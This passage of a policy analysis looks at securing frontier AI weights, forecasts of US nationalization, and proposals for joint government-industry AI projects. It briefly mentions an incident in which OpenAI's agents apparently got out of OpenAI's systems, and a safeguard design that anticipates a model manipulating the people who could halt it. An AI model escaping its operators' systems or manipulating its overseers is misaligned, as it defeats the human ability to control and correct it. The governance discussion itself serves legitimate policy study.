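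*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as running malicious code through an unpatched flaw or using a stolen password. Others bypass the computer defences entirely, such as entering the data centre, tampering with equipment before the company buys it, or bribing or blackmailing an employee. Attackers may also get in through the interface customers use to access the model.

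Their five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describe the strongest attacker a company can probably keep from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attacker the company can probably stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
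| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The first two levels mostly call for practices that any careful company follows, such as prompt software updates and strong login checks. To reach SL3, a company has to treat the weights differently from its other assets. It should keep all copies on a few closely watched systems, cut the number of people with access to the weights, run a programme against insider threats and hire skilled attackers to test the defences. RAND also recommended confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted even while the chips are using them.

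Because model weights are large files, a company can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. At one megabit a second, copying them would take about 93 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Such a limit suits a research cluster well, but it is much harder to impose on computers that serve customers, because a service that sends out a trillion words a day already sends several terabytes in that time.

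The top security levels conflict with the business in the same way. At SL5 the weights belong on a completely isolated network, but selling a chatbot requires connecting the model to millions of outside users. Nevo and colleagues judged that companies could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from the national-security agencies to do so.

Some of this help is hard for companies to buy. Intelligence agencies know which foreign services are trying to steal the weights and what tools they use, but much of that knowledge is classified. Companies also cannot search government files for a job applicant's foreign contacts. Private testers find it harder to imitate a state agency with years to prepare than a criminal gang. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), therefore proposes that the government share intelligence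 with AI companies and open its vetting and attack-testing programmes to them.

Accepting this help would give the government some influence over who works on the model. An agency that vets everyone with access to the weights can in effect keep a scientist off the project, and the company would find it awkward to overrule the agency. This is the only one of the five decisions where a company might willingly hand over some authority, since better security also protects its most valuable property.

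### Gladstone AI's claims of espionage

The urgency of the help depends on how much foreign spies have already taken. The most alarming claims come from Gladstone AI, a small American firm that advises the government on AI and security. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) write that all the frontier AI companies in the United States are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has sources or access inside them. They recommend preparing for a government-backed superintelligence project with security built in from the start.

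They say they interviewed more than 100 people over 12 months, including AI researchers, former state hackers, intelligence professionals and former special-forces soldiers. In earlier research, employees had told the firm that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights and that some executives shut down calls for better security. One researcher recalled a joke at his company that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably taking everything. A former OpenAI researcher argued that its leaders understood the danger but expected little punishment for poor security and a serious loss if they fell behind.

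Readers cannot check most of this, because the sources are anonymous and some passages are blacked out. Employees worried enough about security to speak to outside investigators may not be typical, and few researchers could know what a foreign intelligence service has taken. The joke is evidence about morale, and the former OpenAI researcher said he was guessing.

The public cases cited in a footnote are firmer evidence. Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer took AI trade secrets for the benefit of Chinese firms, and Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave them access to customers' data. These cases show that Chinese spies and thieves target American technology companies and sometimes succeed, but none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

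That gap in the public record is only weak reassurance, because a skilled thief leaves little trace and a victim has reasons to keep quiet. But the footnote does not give enough support for "almost certainly". The report's more modest claim, that a competent state could get in, is much better supported. The RAND work reached a similar view of the top attackers without relying on anonymous accounts of past thefts. The case for better security does not depend on the stronger claim.

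Harris and Harris also point out that many frontier researchers are Chinese nationals, and they say that Beijing exploits family and financial ties, including those of US citizens. A company could respond by screening for specific signs of pressure or by excluding people based on nationality. Exclusion would be unfair to most of the people it affected and, according to Harris and Harris, would remove a large fraction of the people who do the work.

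### Lessons from the nuclear, chemical and health sectors

Governments have dealt before with industries that invest too little in security. Mitch and colleagues compared the rules that American regulators and industry bodies use in such cases and found that a working system needs an institution with enough authority and skill, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for failure.

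Nuclear power has the strictest of these arrangements. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a reactor and must have the required safeguards in place to keep that licence, so the government can stop a plant from operating.

The chemical industry had weaker security rules, even though more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk plant. The government set 18 security standards for the results it wanted and let each plant choose how to meet them. Officials did not update their cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some plants found it no longer relevant. In 2023 the law behind the standards expired, and the agency lost the power to enforce them.

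In health care, the law remained in place but enforcement weakened. The office that protects patients' records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, even as breaches and complaints rose sharply. An official review in 2024 found its audits too narrow to show whether hospitals were protecting electronic records.

The electricity industry's history is closest to that of the AI commitments. Its members wrote voluntary standards for keeping the grid reliable, but some companies did not fully follow them. The industry body itself asked for legal backing, and in 2005, after the great blackout of 2003, Congress gave it the power to penalise companies. A later review still found that its cybersecurity standards fell short of recognised best practice.

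From these cases the researchers developed four options for AI. The ratings in the table are theirs.

| Option | What a company risks if it refuses | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that government enforces by law | Fines or suspension of its operations | High | High | Heavy |
| Security approval for selling to federal agencies | Federal customers | Medium | Medium | Moderate |
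| Certification run by the industry | Its certificate and some reputation | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nothing beyond the help | Low | Low | Light |

These are judgments, because Mitch and colleagues could not establish which existing system produces the best security. Little public data exists on how well the regulated companies perform. The researchers' 17 interviews included relatively few current employees of AI companies, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration in early 2025.

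Still, the ranking is plausible. The executive branch can introduce approval for federal sales without a new law, but the approval would cover only companies that choose to sell to the government. Enforced standards would cover every developer of high-risk models, but they would require Congress to act. Judging by the health and chemical cases, Congress would also have to keep paying for inspectors and renewing the law. An AI rule could also go out of date much faster than a rule about chemical tanks.

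### Company security in 2026

The companies had improved their defences since 2023, from a low base. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its newest model would help someone make a biological weapon. It added limits on outgoing data and began requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. It designed these measures against criminals and other non-state attackers and did not promise to stop the most sophisticated states, so it was aiming for about SL3. Google also adopted stronger measures as its models came closer to being useful for serious cyberattacks. Mitch and colleagues found that company frameworks differed on how to measure dangerous abilities, when to strengthen protection and which controls to use.

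By late 2026 Anthropic was training its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was replacing outside software with its own, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Isolation is a step towards RAND's upper security levels. The vulnerability count is harder to interpret because it measures work done, not how many flaws remain or how serious they are.

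RAND's scale sorts attackers by their people, time and money. It does not directly rank the danger added by the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents were already running on OpenAI's own systems when they got out. A company that uses thousands of such agents in its research has to watch them much as it watches employees with access to secrets, and the agents work faster than any employee.

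By December 2026, Congress had set no minimum security level for frontier AI companies. Amodei had postponed the first stage of training for Anthropic's next flagship model from November to January, partly to strengthen its safeguards, and said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by then. Anthropic therefore still decided whether its security was good enough to go ahead with training.

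## The argument that governments will inevitably take part, 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that companies would soon lose the power to make choices like Anthropic's, over whether its security was good enough to keep training. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling future AI systems until the company fired him that April, by his account for showing a safety document to outside experts. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he then launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that does complex office work at least as well as people) alongside *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. The fund gave him a financial interest in AGI arriving soon, though no obvious one in a government takeover.

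In the fourth essay, *IV. The Project*, he wrote that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

### The four premises

Aschenbrenner did not number his steps, but the argument needs four:

1. Superintelligence will be decisive for military power.
2. Start-ups cannot protect it from the spies of a determined state.
3. No state leaves power of that kind in private hands.
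4. Officials will recognise all this in time to have a government project under way by 2027 or 2028.

He called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", yet he spends most of the essay explaining why the United States would need a project. It would need one to keep spies out, to put superintelligence under a proper chain of command, to handle dangers that competing companies might neglect in their hurry, and to lead a coalition of democracies. But a need leads to a project only if officials notice it, agree on the remedy and can carry it out, so the forecast could fail even if the first three premises are all true.

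He expected the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought literal nationalization possible but expected something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers. He noted that his project would be unusually private by the standard of nuclear weapons, for which private firms make parts but may never hold a finished weapon. He expected companies to sell civilian versions once the danger had passed, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

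### Military power and espionage

Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence would probably make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months might decide a war. Both claims depend on how fast AI improves. Kannegieter (2024) objected in August that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Two years later this objection was much weaker, as the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Still, a model can be very useful for hacking without making the US arsenal obsolete.

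For predicting what governments will do, whether officials believe the first premise matters more than whether it is true. The Cairo Review points out that company leaders encourage this belief. The more often they compare their products to nuclear weapons, the stronger the case for taking decisions away from them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison because the same chips run video games and medical scanners. He profits from selling the chips, but he is right that they have many uses.

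An official can also believe in AI's military value without accepting the rest of the argument. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" meant to help China, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). A president who thinks AI is powerful but not especially dangerous has good reason to want the best models for the armed forces but little reason to take charge of building them.

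Aschenbrenner wrote that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project". He said protection against a full Chinese espionage effort would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and guards for the data centres. The RAND researchers who devised the five security levels also judged that companies would probably need the national-security agencies' help against the most capable states, so the second premise has solid support.

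Aschenbrenner's prediction with a deadline is harder to assess. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that the United States would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, which means by June 2026. Harris and Harris's claim that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier company would be consistent with this, but the public cases they cite do not prove it. The theft of an idea is even harder to prove than the theft of model weights, because a Chinese team may have had the same idea independently.

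Even if Aschenbrenner was right about espionage, it does not follow that the AI companies must merge. Defence contractors guard secret designs under government rules and remain private companies with their own management, as he implicitly accepts in his comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Espionage is a strong reason for the government to help decide how securely a company keeps its models, but a much weaker reason to merge the companies.

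### Private hands

Aschenbrenner defended the third premise by asking readers to imagine Elon Musk, or a nonprofit board, with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He added that AI companies' special governance structures had collapsed at their first test, apparently meaning OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Courts, the constitution and officers' refusal to obey illegal orders have restrained the US government for far longer.

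This is a good argument about who ought to hold such power, but "no state leaves such power in private hands" is too strong as a statement about what states do. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examined 35 past American technologies. They counted a project as government-led if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the result. That was true of 78% of very expensive projects, 63% of ambitious scientific ones, 40% of technologies that spread through the whole economy and 23% of earlier AI systems. It was also true of 57% of technologies with both helpful and harmful uses, so private projects produced more than four in ten of the technologies that could do serious harm. But the count covers only development. Aschenbrenner was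 also talking about who commands the finished weapon, and the state has held that command much more consistently.

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok made the historical objection in July 2024. He accepted that investment would grow enormously and produce AGI, and that AGI would be essential to military competition. But he argued that every tank and missile depends on electricity, and no government ran a Manhattan Project for it. He said the same of explosives, steel, computing and the internet. Governments bought these things, often without being the largest customer.

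Tabarrok argues that armies need to protect only the last steps of production. A rival with plenty of electricity and jet engines still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the right engineers and blueprints. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments directly oversee so much of the supply chain.

The disagreement is over whether a trained model is more like a bomb or more like electric power. According to Aschenbrenner's own figures, which Tabarrok used in his argument, GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks, but 14% to 23% inside Devin, a program that helps a model work through a job in steps. If customers add most of the value, the Pentagon can buy the same model as everyone else and keep its own additions secret.

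His history is a little too simple. The internet grew out of ARPANET, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney treat as a government-led consortium, and the government was certainly more than a customer when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952. But the mills went back to their owners and the internet passed largely into private hands, so neither case gives Aschenbrenner's argument much support.

The best answer to Tabarrok is that, with AI, the hard step is training the model. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, while a few engineers at a start-up can build effective additions in a few months. A foreign intelligence service that steals the weights has therefore skipped the hard step, whereas a country that stole electricity would still have to do the hard work of building a bomber. Better models may also need fewer additions, in which case the GPT-4 figures would be a poor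 guide to later models.

Tabarrok's comparison therefore fails for the weights, though it still holds for what a company builds and for who owns the company.

Adam Thierer writes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or even state ownership. If he is right, such calls are weak evidence that control will follow.

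### The date

Aschenbrenner based his timetable on the response to Covid. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in authority seemed worried, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expected a similarly sudden response to AI around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration (such as an AI helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems on its own) or the exposure of Chinese spies inside the AI companies.

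Covid does show how fast Congress can spend. But Operation Warp Speed left the vaccine research to companies, so the pandemic is also a precedent for government funding without a takeover.

The atomic bomb is a less encouraging precedent for speed. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, officials formed a committee, gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, and later ignored a British finding that a bomb was inevitable for months. The full effort began in December 1941, the month the United States entered the war. Aschenbrenner described this history himself and expected the government to be late and clumsy again.

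Aschenbrenner underestimated the risk that the government would act too late for his forecast to come true. In Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop, four of the 11 participants thought that AI able to transform research might arrive before a slow-moving government had a plan. Faster progress makes a government project seem more urgent but leaves less time to set one up. Officials could still intervene in a company at the last moment, without a new agency or a vote in Congress. That would be dramatic, but it would hardly be the merged team at a secure site that he described.

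No joint project existed in December 2026. His window runs to the end of 2028, so this does not refute him.

### Soft nationalization

Later in 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke started from similar premises: private American companies lead in AI, AI matters to national security, and Washington gives high priority to staying ahead of China. But they forecast that the government would extend its control one policy at a time, and they described 13 sets of tools for doing so.

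| Area | Lighter tools | Heavier tools |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring data, inspections | Officials stationed inside the company |
| Management | Government advisers | Board seats, power to appoint executives |
| Joint work | Contracts, shared research | Merger of AI teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Licences, approval before training, a ban |
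| Customers | Identity checks, lists of major customers | Government as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports of misuse | Licences for particular uses, bans on others |
| Computing power | Reports on chips and clusters | Caps, permits, state-owned clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Travel limits, state employment |
| Research | Classification, export limits | State ownership of the intellectual property |
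| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Compulsory practices, attack tests by agencies |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | An off switch in an agency's hands |
| Shares | Minority stake | Golden share, majority stake, full purchase |
| Profits | Limits on moving profits abroad | Special taxes, caps on investors' returns |

Several of these have American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. The government took control of the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009.

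Cheng and Katzke expect officials to combine tools as events require, choosing a package that resolves the security concern and is legal and politically possible. They illustrate this with three invented scenarios. In the first, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers, and Washington restricts key researchers' travel and posts liaison officers in the companies. In the second, set in 2029, intelligence agencies discover Chinese drone swarms, and Washington demands security clearances, board seats and permits for computing power. The state buys a company outright only in the third, set in 2035, and that company is not Google but a biotech start-up whose AI can design viruses against particular ethnic groups.

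They expect the escalation to be gradual partly because officials concentrate on present security problems, while many AI researchers worry about superintelligence. One co-author wrote to a reader that if officials took three to five years to become as alarmed as the researchers, they would use some of the lighter tools in the meantime. The process had already begun with the 2022 chip export controls and Biden's 2023 reporting order.

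They give three reasons why total nationalization would be a last resort. Officials would fear ending the competition between companies that put the United States ahead. The owners of the leading AI teams, such as Google and Microsoft, were worth more than $1 trillion each, and their AI work was so entangled with their other business that a takeover would meet enormous legal and political resistance. Less drastic measures would also probably be enough. Cost has since become a stronger objection. By September 2026, even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are not part of larger businesses, were heading for valuations of about $1 trillion, according to NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*.

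The theory's weakness is that almost any government action can count as evidence for it. One reader objected that most American industries are heavily regulated and nobody calls them softly nationalized. Cheng and Katzke accepted that the label doesn't fit some individual tools. Government control can also decrease. Trump abolished Biden's reporting requirement, which was an early step on the path they described.

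Their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is also narrower than it looks. They describe him as predicting that the government will consolidate and nationalize frontier research, but he said his project need not look like literal nationalization. Both sides expect private companies to operate under heavy government influence. They disagree about whether there will be one programme or many separate measures, and whether the change will come suddenly.

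### Four triggers

The Cairo Review's path from visibility to permission to classified work, written after the first clashes of 2026, combines the two pictures. In the third stage companies would also come to depend on defence contracts and get priority access to chips and power. Four developments could push Washington to that stage or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer calls general release unsafe.
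- Officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in ability, or cannot assess it independently.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models for work such as cyber operations, targeting or strategic warning, and demand assured access and the right to override the developer.
- A rival shocks Washington, for example through a Chinese breakthrough or proof that it has paired frontier models with its military in a threatening way.

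Mythos came close to the first when Anthropic withheld it from the public. The second became more likely when the reporting duty ended, since officials now depend on what companies choose to tell them. The Pentagon partly controls the third, because a military that can switch between several suppliers has less need to override any one of them. Only the fourth is largely outside the control of both Washington and the companies.

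None of the four leads directly to ownership. The Cairo Review expects disputes over compensation, intellectual property, antitrust law and the constitution to deter a takeover unless something drastic happens. It thinks the industry is more likely to stay privately owned and work much like the defence sector. It also warns that each time Washington interferes with access to an American model, foreign customers have more reason to choose a Chinese one whose weights they can download.

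### Involvement, control and ownership

The word "inevitable" covers three claims that need separate evidence. One is that government will be involved. It already was in June 2024, when officials were collecting reports from AI developers, so this was a safe prediction. Aschenbrenner's remark that the federal government would "of course" step in if a company developed superintelligence tomorrow supports this claim but little else.

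A stronger claim is that government will control the five decisions, meaning that its choice prevails when a company disagrees. This may be true of some of them and not others. The danger of theft favours government control over security and access, and military dependence favours control over use. Aschenbrenner also wanted a government chain of command for the decision to delay. He imagined officials weighing a three-month pause for safety against intelligence that China had stolen the weights and was racing ahead. Companies would struggle to make that choice alone, if only because they would lack the intelligence. But this is again an argument that government should decide, not that it will, and an administration that dislikes delay may not want to.

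The claim that government will own the companies has the least support. Aschenbrenner did not need it, and Cheng and Katzke argue against it.

### Altman and Karp

In 2026 two chief executives spoke openly about nationalization. Over the weekend before 4 March, during the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI said it had long seemed to him that building AGI might be better as a government project, though this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism. In Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), he promises to defer to the government but also says that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, so he meant to keep that decision for the company. He called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

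By September Altman was speaking more warmly about government involvement. Commerce Secretary Lutnick interviewed him at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where Altman called the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process". He said that closer engagement with governments would matter more as AI advanced, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). However, he was waiting to release the model, which gave him good reason to be polite about its reviewers.

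Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data software to the military and other agencies. In early March he told an investors' summit that an industry which took away white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military was inviting nationalization (Fortune, 2026). In June he predicted that full nationalization would be the mainstream position of the American left within two years (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50% of AI companies*).

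In September, Karp made a different argument on CNBC. He said that companies facing unlimited liability for what their models might do could only go to the government and say "Nationalise us, please". Pressed on whether the government should take over, he said he was unsure and predicted that offering it half the business would make the company's value collapse. Amir (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp reckons OpenAI will never IPO*, reports that Karp expected this liability to be the main obstacle to OpenAI going public.

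Karp's point about liability is a serious one, because liability gives companies a reason to seek government involvement. But a government can take over a risk without taking over the company. The US government promised to cover DuPont's losses and liabilities at Hanford, and DuPont stayed private. Anthropic had also reportedly filed confidentially for a stock-market listing by then, which would be an unusual step for a company hoping to be nationalized.

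### Forecasts and surveys

The most careful forecast comes from the 2025 workshop. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated who would build the first AI that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI methods, assuming this happened in the United States by 2035. On average they gave a government-led project a 34% chance, with the experts at 40% and the forecasters at 28%.

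The 34% breaks down into 14% for a consortium under government leadership, 9% for a single contractor, 4% for a government laboratory, 4% for nationalization midway and 3% for legal compulsion. The two routes that end in a government laboratory account for 8 of the 34 percentage points. Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a government-led project if there was one.

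The strict definition excluded projects where the White House could halt a training run but did not acquire the model, and projects where the law only required the company to hand over a copy. A close partnership could easily exist in the other 66% of cases. The participants were also very unsure, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%, and three hours of discussion barely changed their estimates. The organisers' tool gave 59% when it weighted all five groups of past technologies equally, so participants evidently thought that AI differed from the precedents.

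Other figures measure different things. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated the chance that a nationalized organisation would develop the first AGI, in *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*. Another Metaculus page, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?*, distinguished "soft" from "hard" nationalization. Octagon AI reported the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events.

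| Source and date | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | First AGI comes from a nationalized organisation | 12% (69 forecasters) |
| Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025 | Government-led project builds and acquires the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold | 34% (11 participants) |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Some frontier AI company is nationalized before 2030 | 75% soft, 40% hard (two forecasters) |
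| Octagon AI, about June 2026 | US government takes control of an AI company or project before 2030 | 40% (market price) |

Two forecasters are too few to draw conclusions from, and the market's 40% depends on how its rules define taking control. None of the larger groups treated a government project or nationalization as inevitable.

Public opinion affects what politicians will attempt, though it is a separate matter from probability. A 2026 survey of 1,690 US adults by the polling firm Verasight found 69% in favour of making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies*. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* adds that 89% wanted companies to publish their internal safety tests and 81% wanted the government to be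 able to block releases considered too risky. The stock transfer would mainly share wealth, while the power to block releases would move one of the five decisions to the government. People can easily agree that someone should stop a model that is too risky, but the survey leaves open who would judge the risk.

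## Designs for a joint government and industry project, 2024 to 2025

Aschenbrenner predicted a government project but left most of its rules open. Over the next fifteen months, a congressional commission and several researchers proposed designs for such a project. The designs differ widely on who would have the power to stop the work.

### The commission's call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human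 minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence.

The commissioners proposed that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also proposed that the secretary of defense give a "DX" rating to the goods that AI developers need. DX is the higher of the two ratings in the Defense Production Act's priority system, so suppliers would have to fill the project's orders for chips or power equipment before almost anyone else's.

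These steps would set the project's pace and little else. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry. They did, but the Hanford contract gave the government the plant, the plutonium and the patents. If an AI company keeps the model weights, the government is only a large customer. The word "acquiring" suggests that the commissioners wanted more than that, but they did not say how much more.

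When asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. He also thought Americans should assume that China might surprise them at any time, without waiting for intelligence agencies to report a Chinese lead. The Manhattan Project is a reason to be wary of that assumption. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that several of the Manhattan Project's scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious.

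### Belfield's partnership with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) of the University of Cambridge proposed a partnership between the US government, friendly democracies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. His main model was the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds under American leadership while allies share the costs and get access according to what they contribute. He acknowledged that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

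The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on money, partners and a site. They promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, because other customers will already have ordered the current one.
2. The partnership builds a computing cluster and trains a frontier model, with risk assessments throughout. Users in member countries reach the model online, or licensed firms there receive the weights under close monitoring.
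3. If the pilot succeeds, the members pay for a larger cluster and a better model. They face this choice again every one to two years.
4. Private and national projects join. Chipmakers sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time.
5. The partnership offers rivals such as China evidence about its training runs, and possibly inspections, but not membership.

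The fourth phase would not ban private frontier training. A company that stayed out could still train smaller models, adapt the partnership's models, or buy the older chips once the partnership had moved on to newer ones.

Belfield expected the US government to make the final decisions, because voting could end in deadlock or leave Washington outvoted. Allies and companies would receive notice, give their views and keep the right to withdraw. This right would be most useful to a company at the start, when it could leave and still buy the same chips as everyone else. By the fourth phase, leaving would mean losing access to the newest chips. Allies would keep more bargaining power than companies, since the Dutch firm ASML makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan's TSMC makes the best chips. But the clusters would be in the United States under American guard, and the Asian allies rely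 on American military protection.

Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project came first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. It came second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and several assume that the allies would be far enough ahead to take their time.

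The design also assumes that frontier training will keep getting more expensive, until it costs hundreds of billions of dollars and few companies can pay. Belfield wrote that his proposals would be much less compelling if better methods reduced the need for computing power. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its frontier models had used less than 10^26 operations. This is a problem for the fourth phase because a large cluster of older chips can do that much work, so denying a company the newest chips would not necessarily keep it from the frontier.

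### Bostrom's open investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), proposed a model that started from existing companies. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them.

The company would decide what to develop, whom to sell it to and what limits to put on its use. The host government could block a product, halt work on stronger models until the company met safety and security standards, and insist on vetting staff. In return, the government would promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom saw an advantage in dividing power this way, since neither the company nor the government could easily act alone.

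Investors would need reasons to believe the promise. Bostrom suggested laws, treaties, data centres in several countries and, as another possible measure, a remote switch. Each of a group of countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, it would take six countries staying silent to stop the computers. The US government would be very unlikely to accept this for machines its armed forces used, and as the host it could try to remove the switch.

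Bostrom also argued that worldwide shareholding would be fairer than a US state project. He compared the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If a fraction *p* of people share something equally and everyone else has nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that belonged equally to all of them would score about 0.96. Bostrom put world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

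The comparison works better for money than for control. Bostrom's illustration includes shares with 1,000 votes each, some of which go to founders. If such shares made up 1% of the total and the rest had one vote each, that 1% would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom also wanted votes to be widely spread, but founders who had built a successful company would have little reason to agree. Elections also let people without savings influence a state project if it stays under democratic control, though Bostrom doubted that it would.

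It would also be hard to distinguish regulating a company from expropriating it. A host government could lawfully stop sales to foreigners, as Lutnick did in June 2026, and destroy much of what foreign shareholders had paid for without taking any shares. Bostrom accepted that rival states would probably continue their own projects because they feared such restrictions. He also thought that if AI advanced very quickly, ordinary rule-making would be too slow, so officials might have to meet the company's leaders regularly or work inside the company.

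### Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse assumed that the US government had already taken direct control of AGI development and asked how to make that less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should take control. In her design, a board of civilian experts decides whether the project may train a model at a new scale or use one in its own research. Before each major step, the technical teams must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is acceptably safe. More than a simple majority of the board must agree. Congress would give the board its legal powers.

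Halting a training run would be much easier than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run through a single duty officer, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Staff would have to justify the halt within about an hour. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested copying a 1959 government alert system for urgent warnings. In its first year, that system cut the time it took critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

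She acknowledged that nobody could yet write a convincing safety case for models far more capable than those of 2025, so pauses would probably be necessary. Her design therefore conflicts with the commission's. A president who had obtained billions of dollars to beat China would face a board required to stop the project until scientists solved problems that might take years. The board's independence would then matter more than its expertise. Its closest precedent, the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities, has up to five members, confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. But the Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can issue binding decisions, though mainly to power companies and not to a president's own priority programme.

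### Who would decide

| Decision | Commission | Belfield | Bostrom | Hastings-Woodhouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | Congress sets the goal, contracts settle the rest | US government, after consulting allies and companies | Company | Project leaders propose, board approves large training runs |
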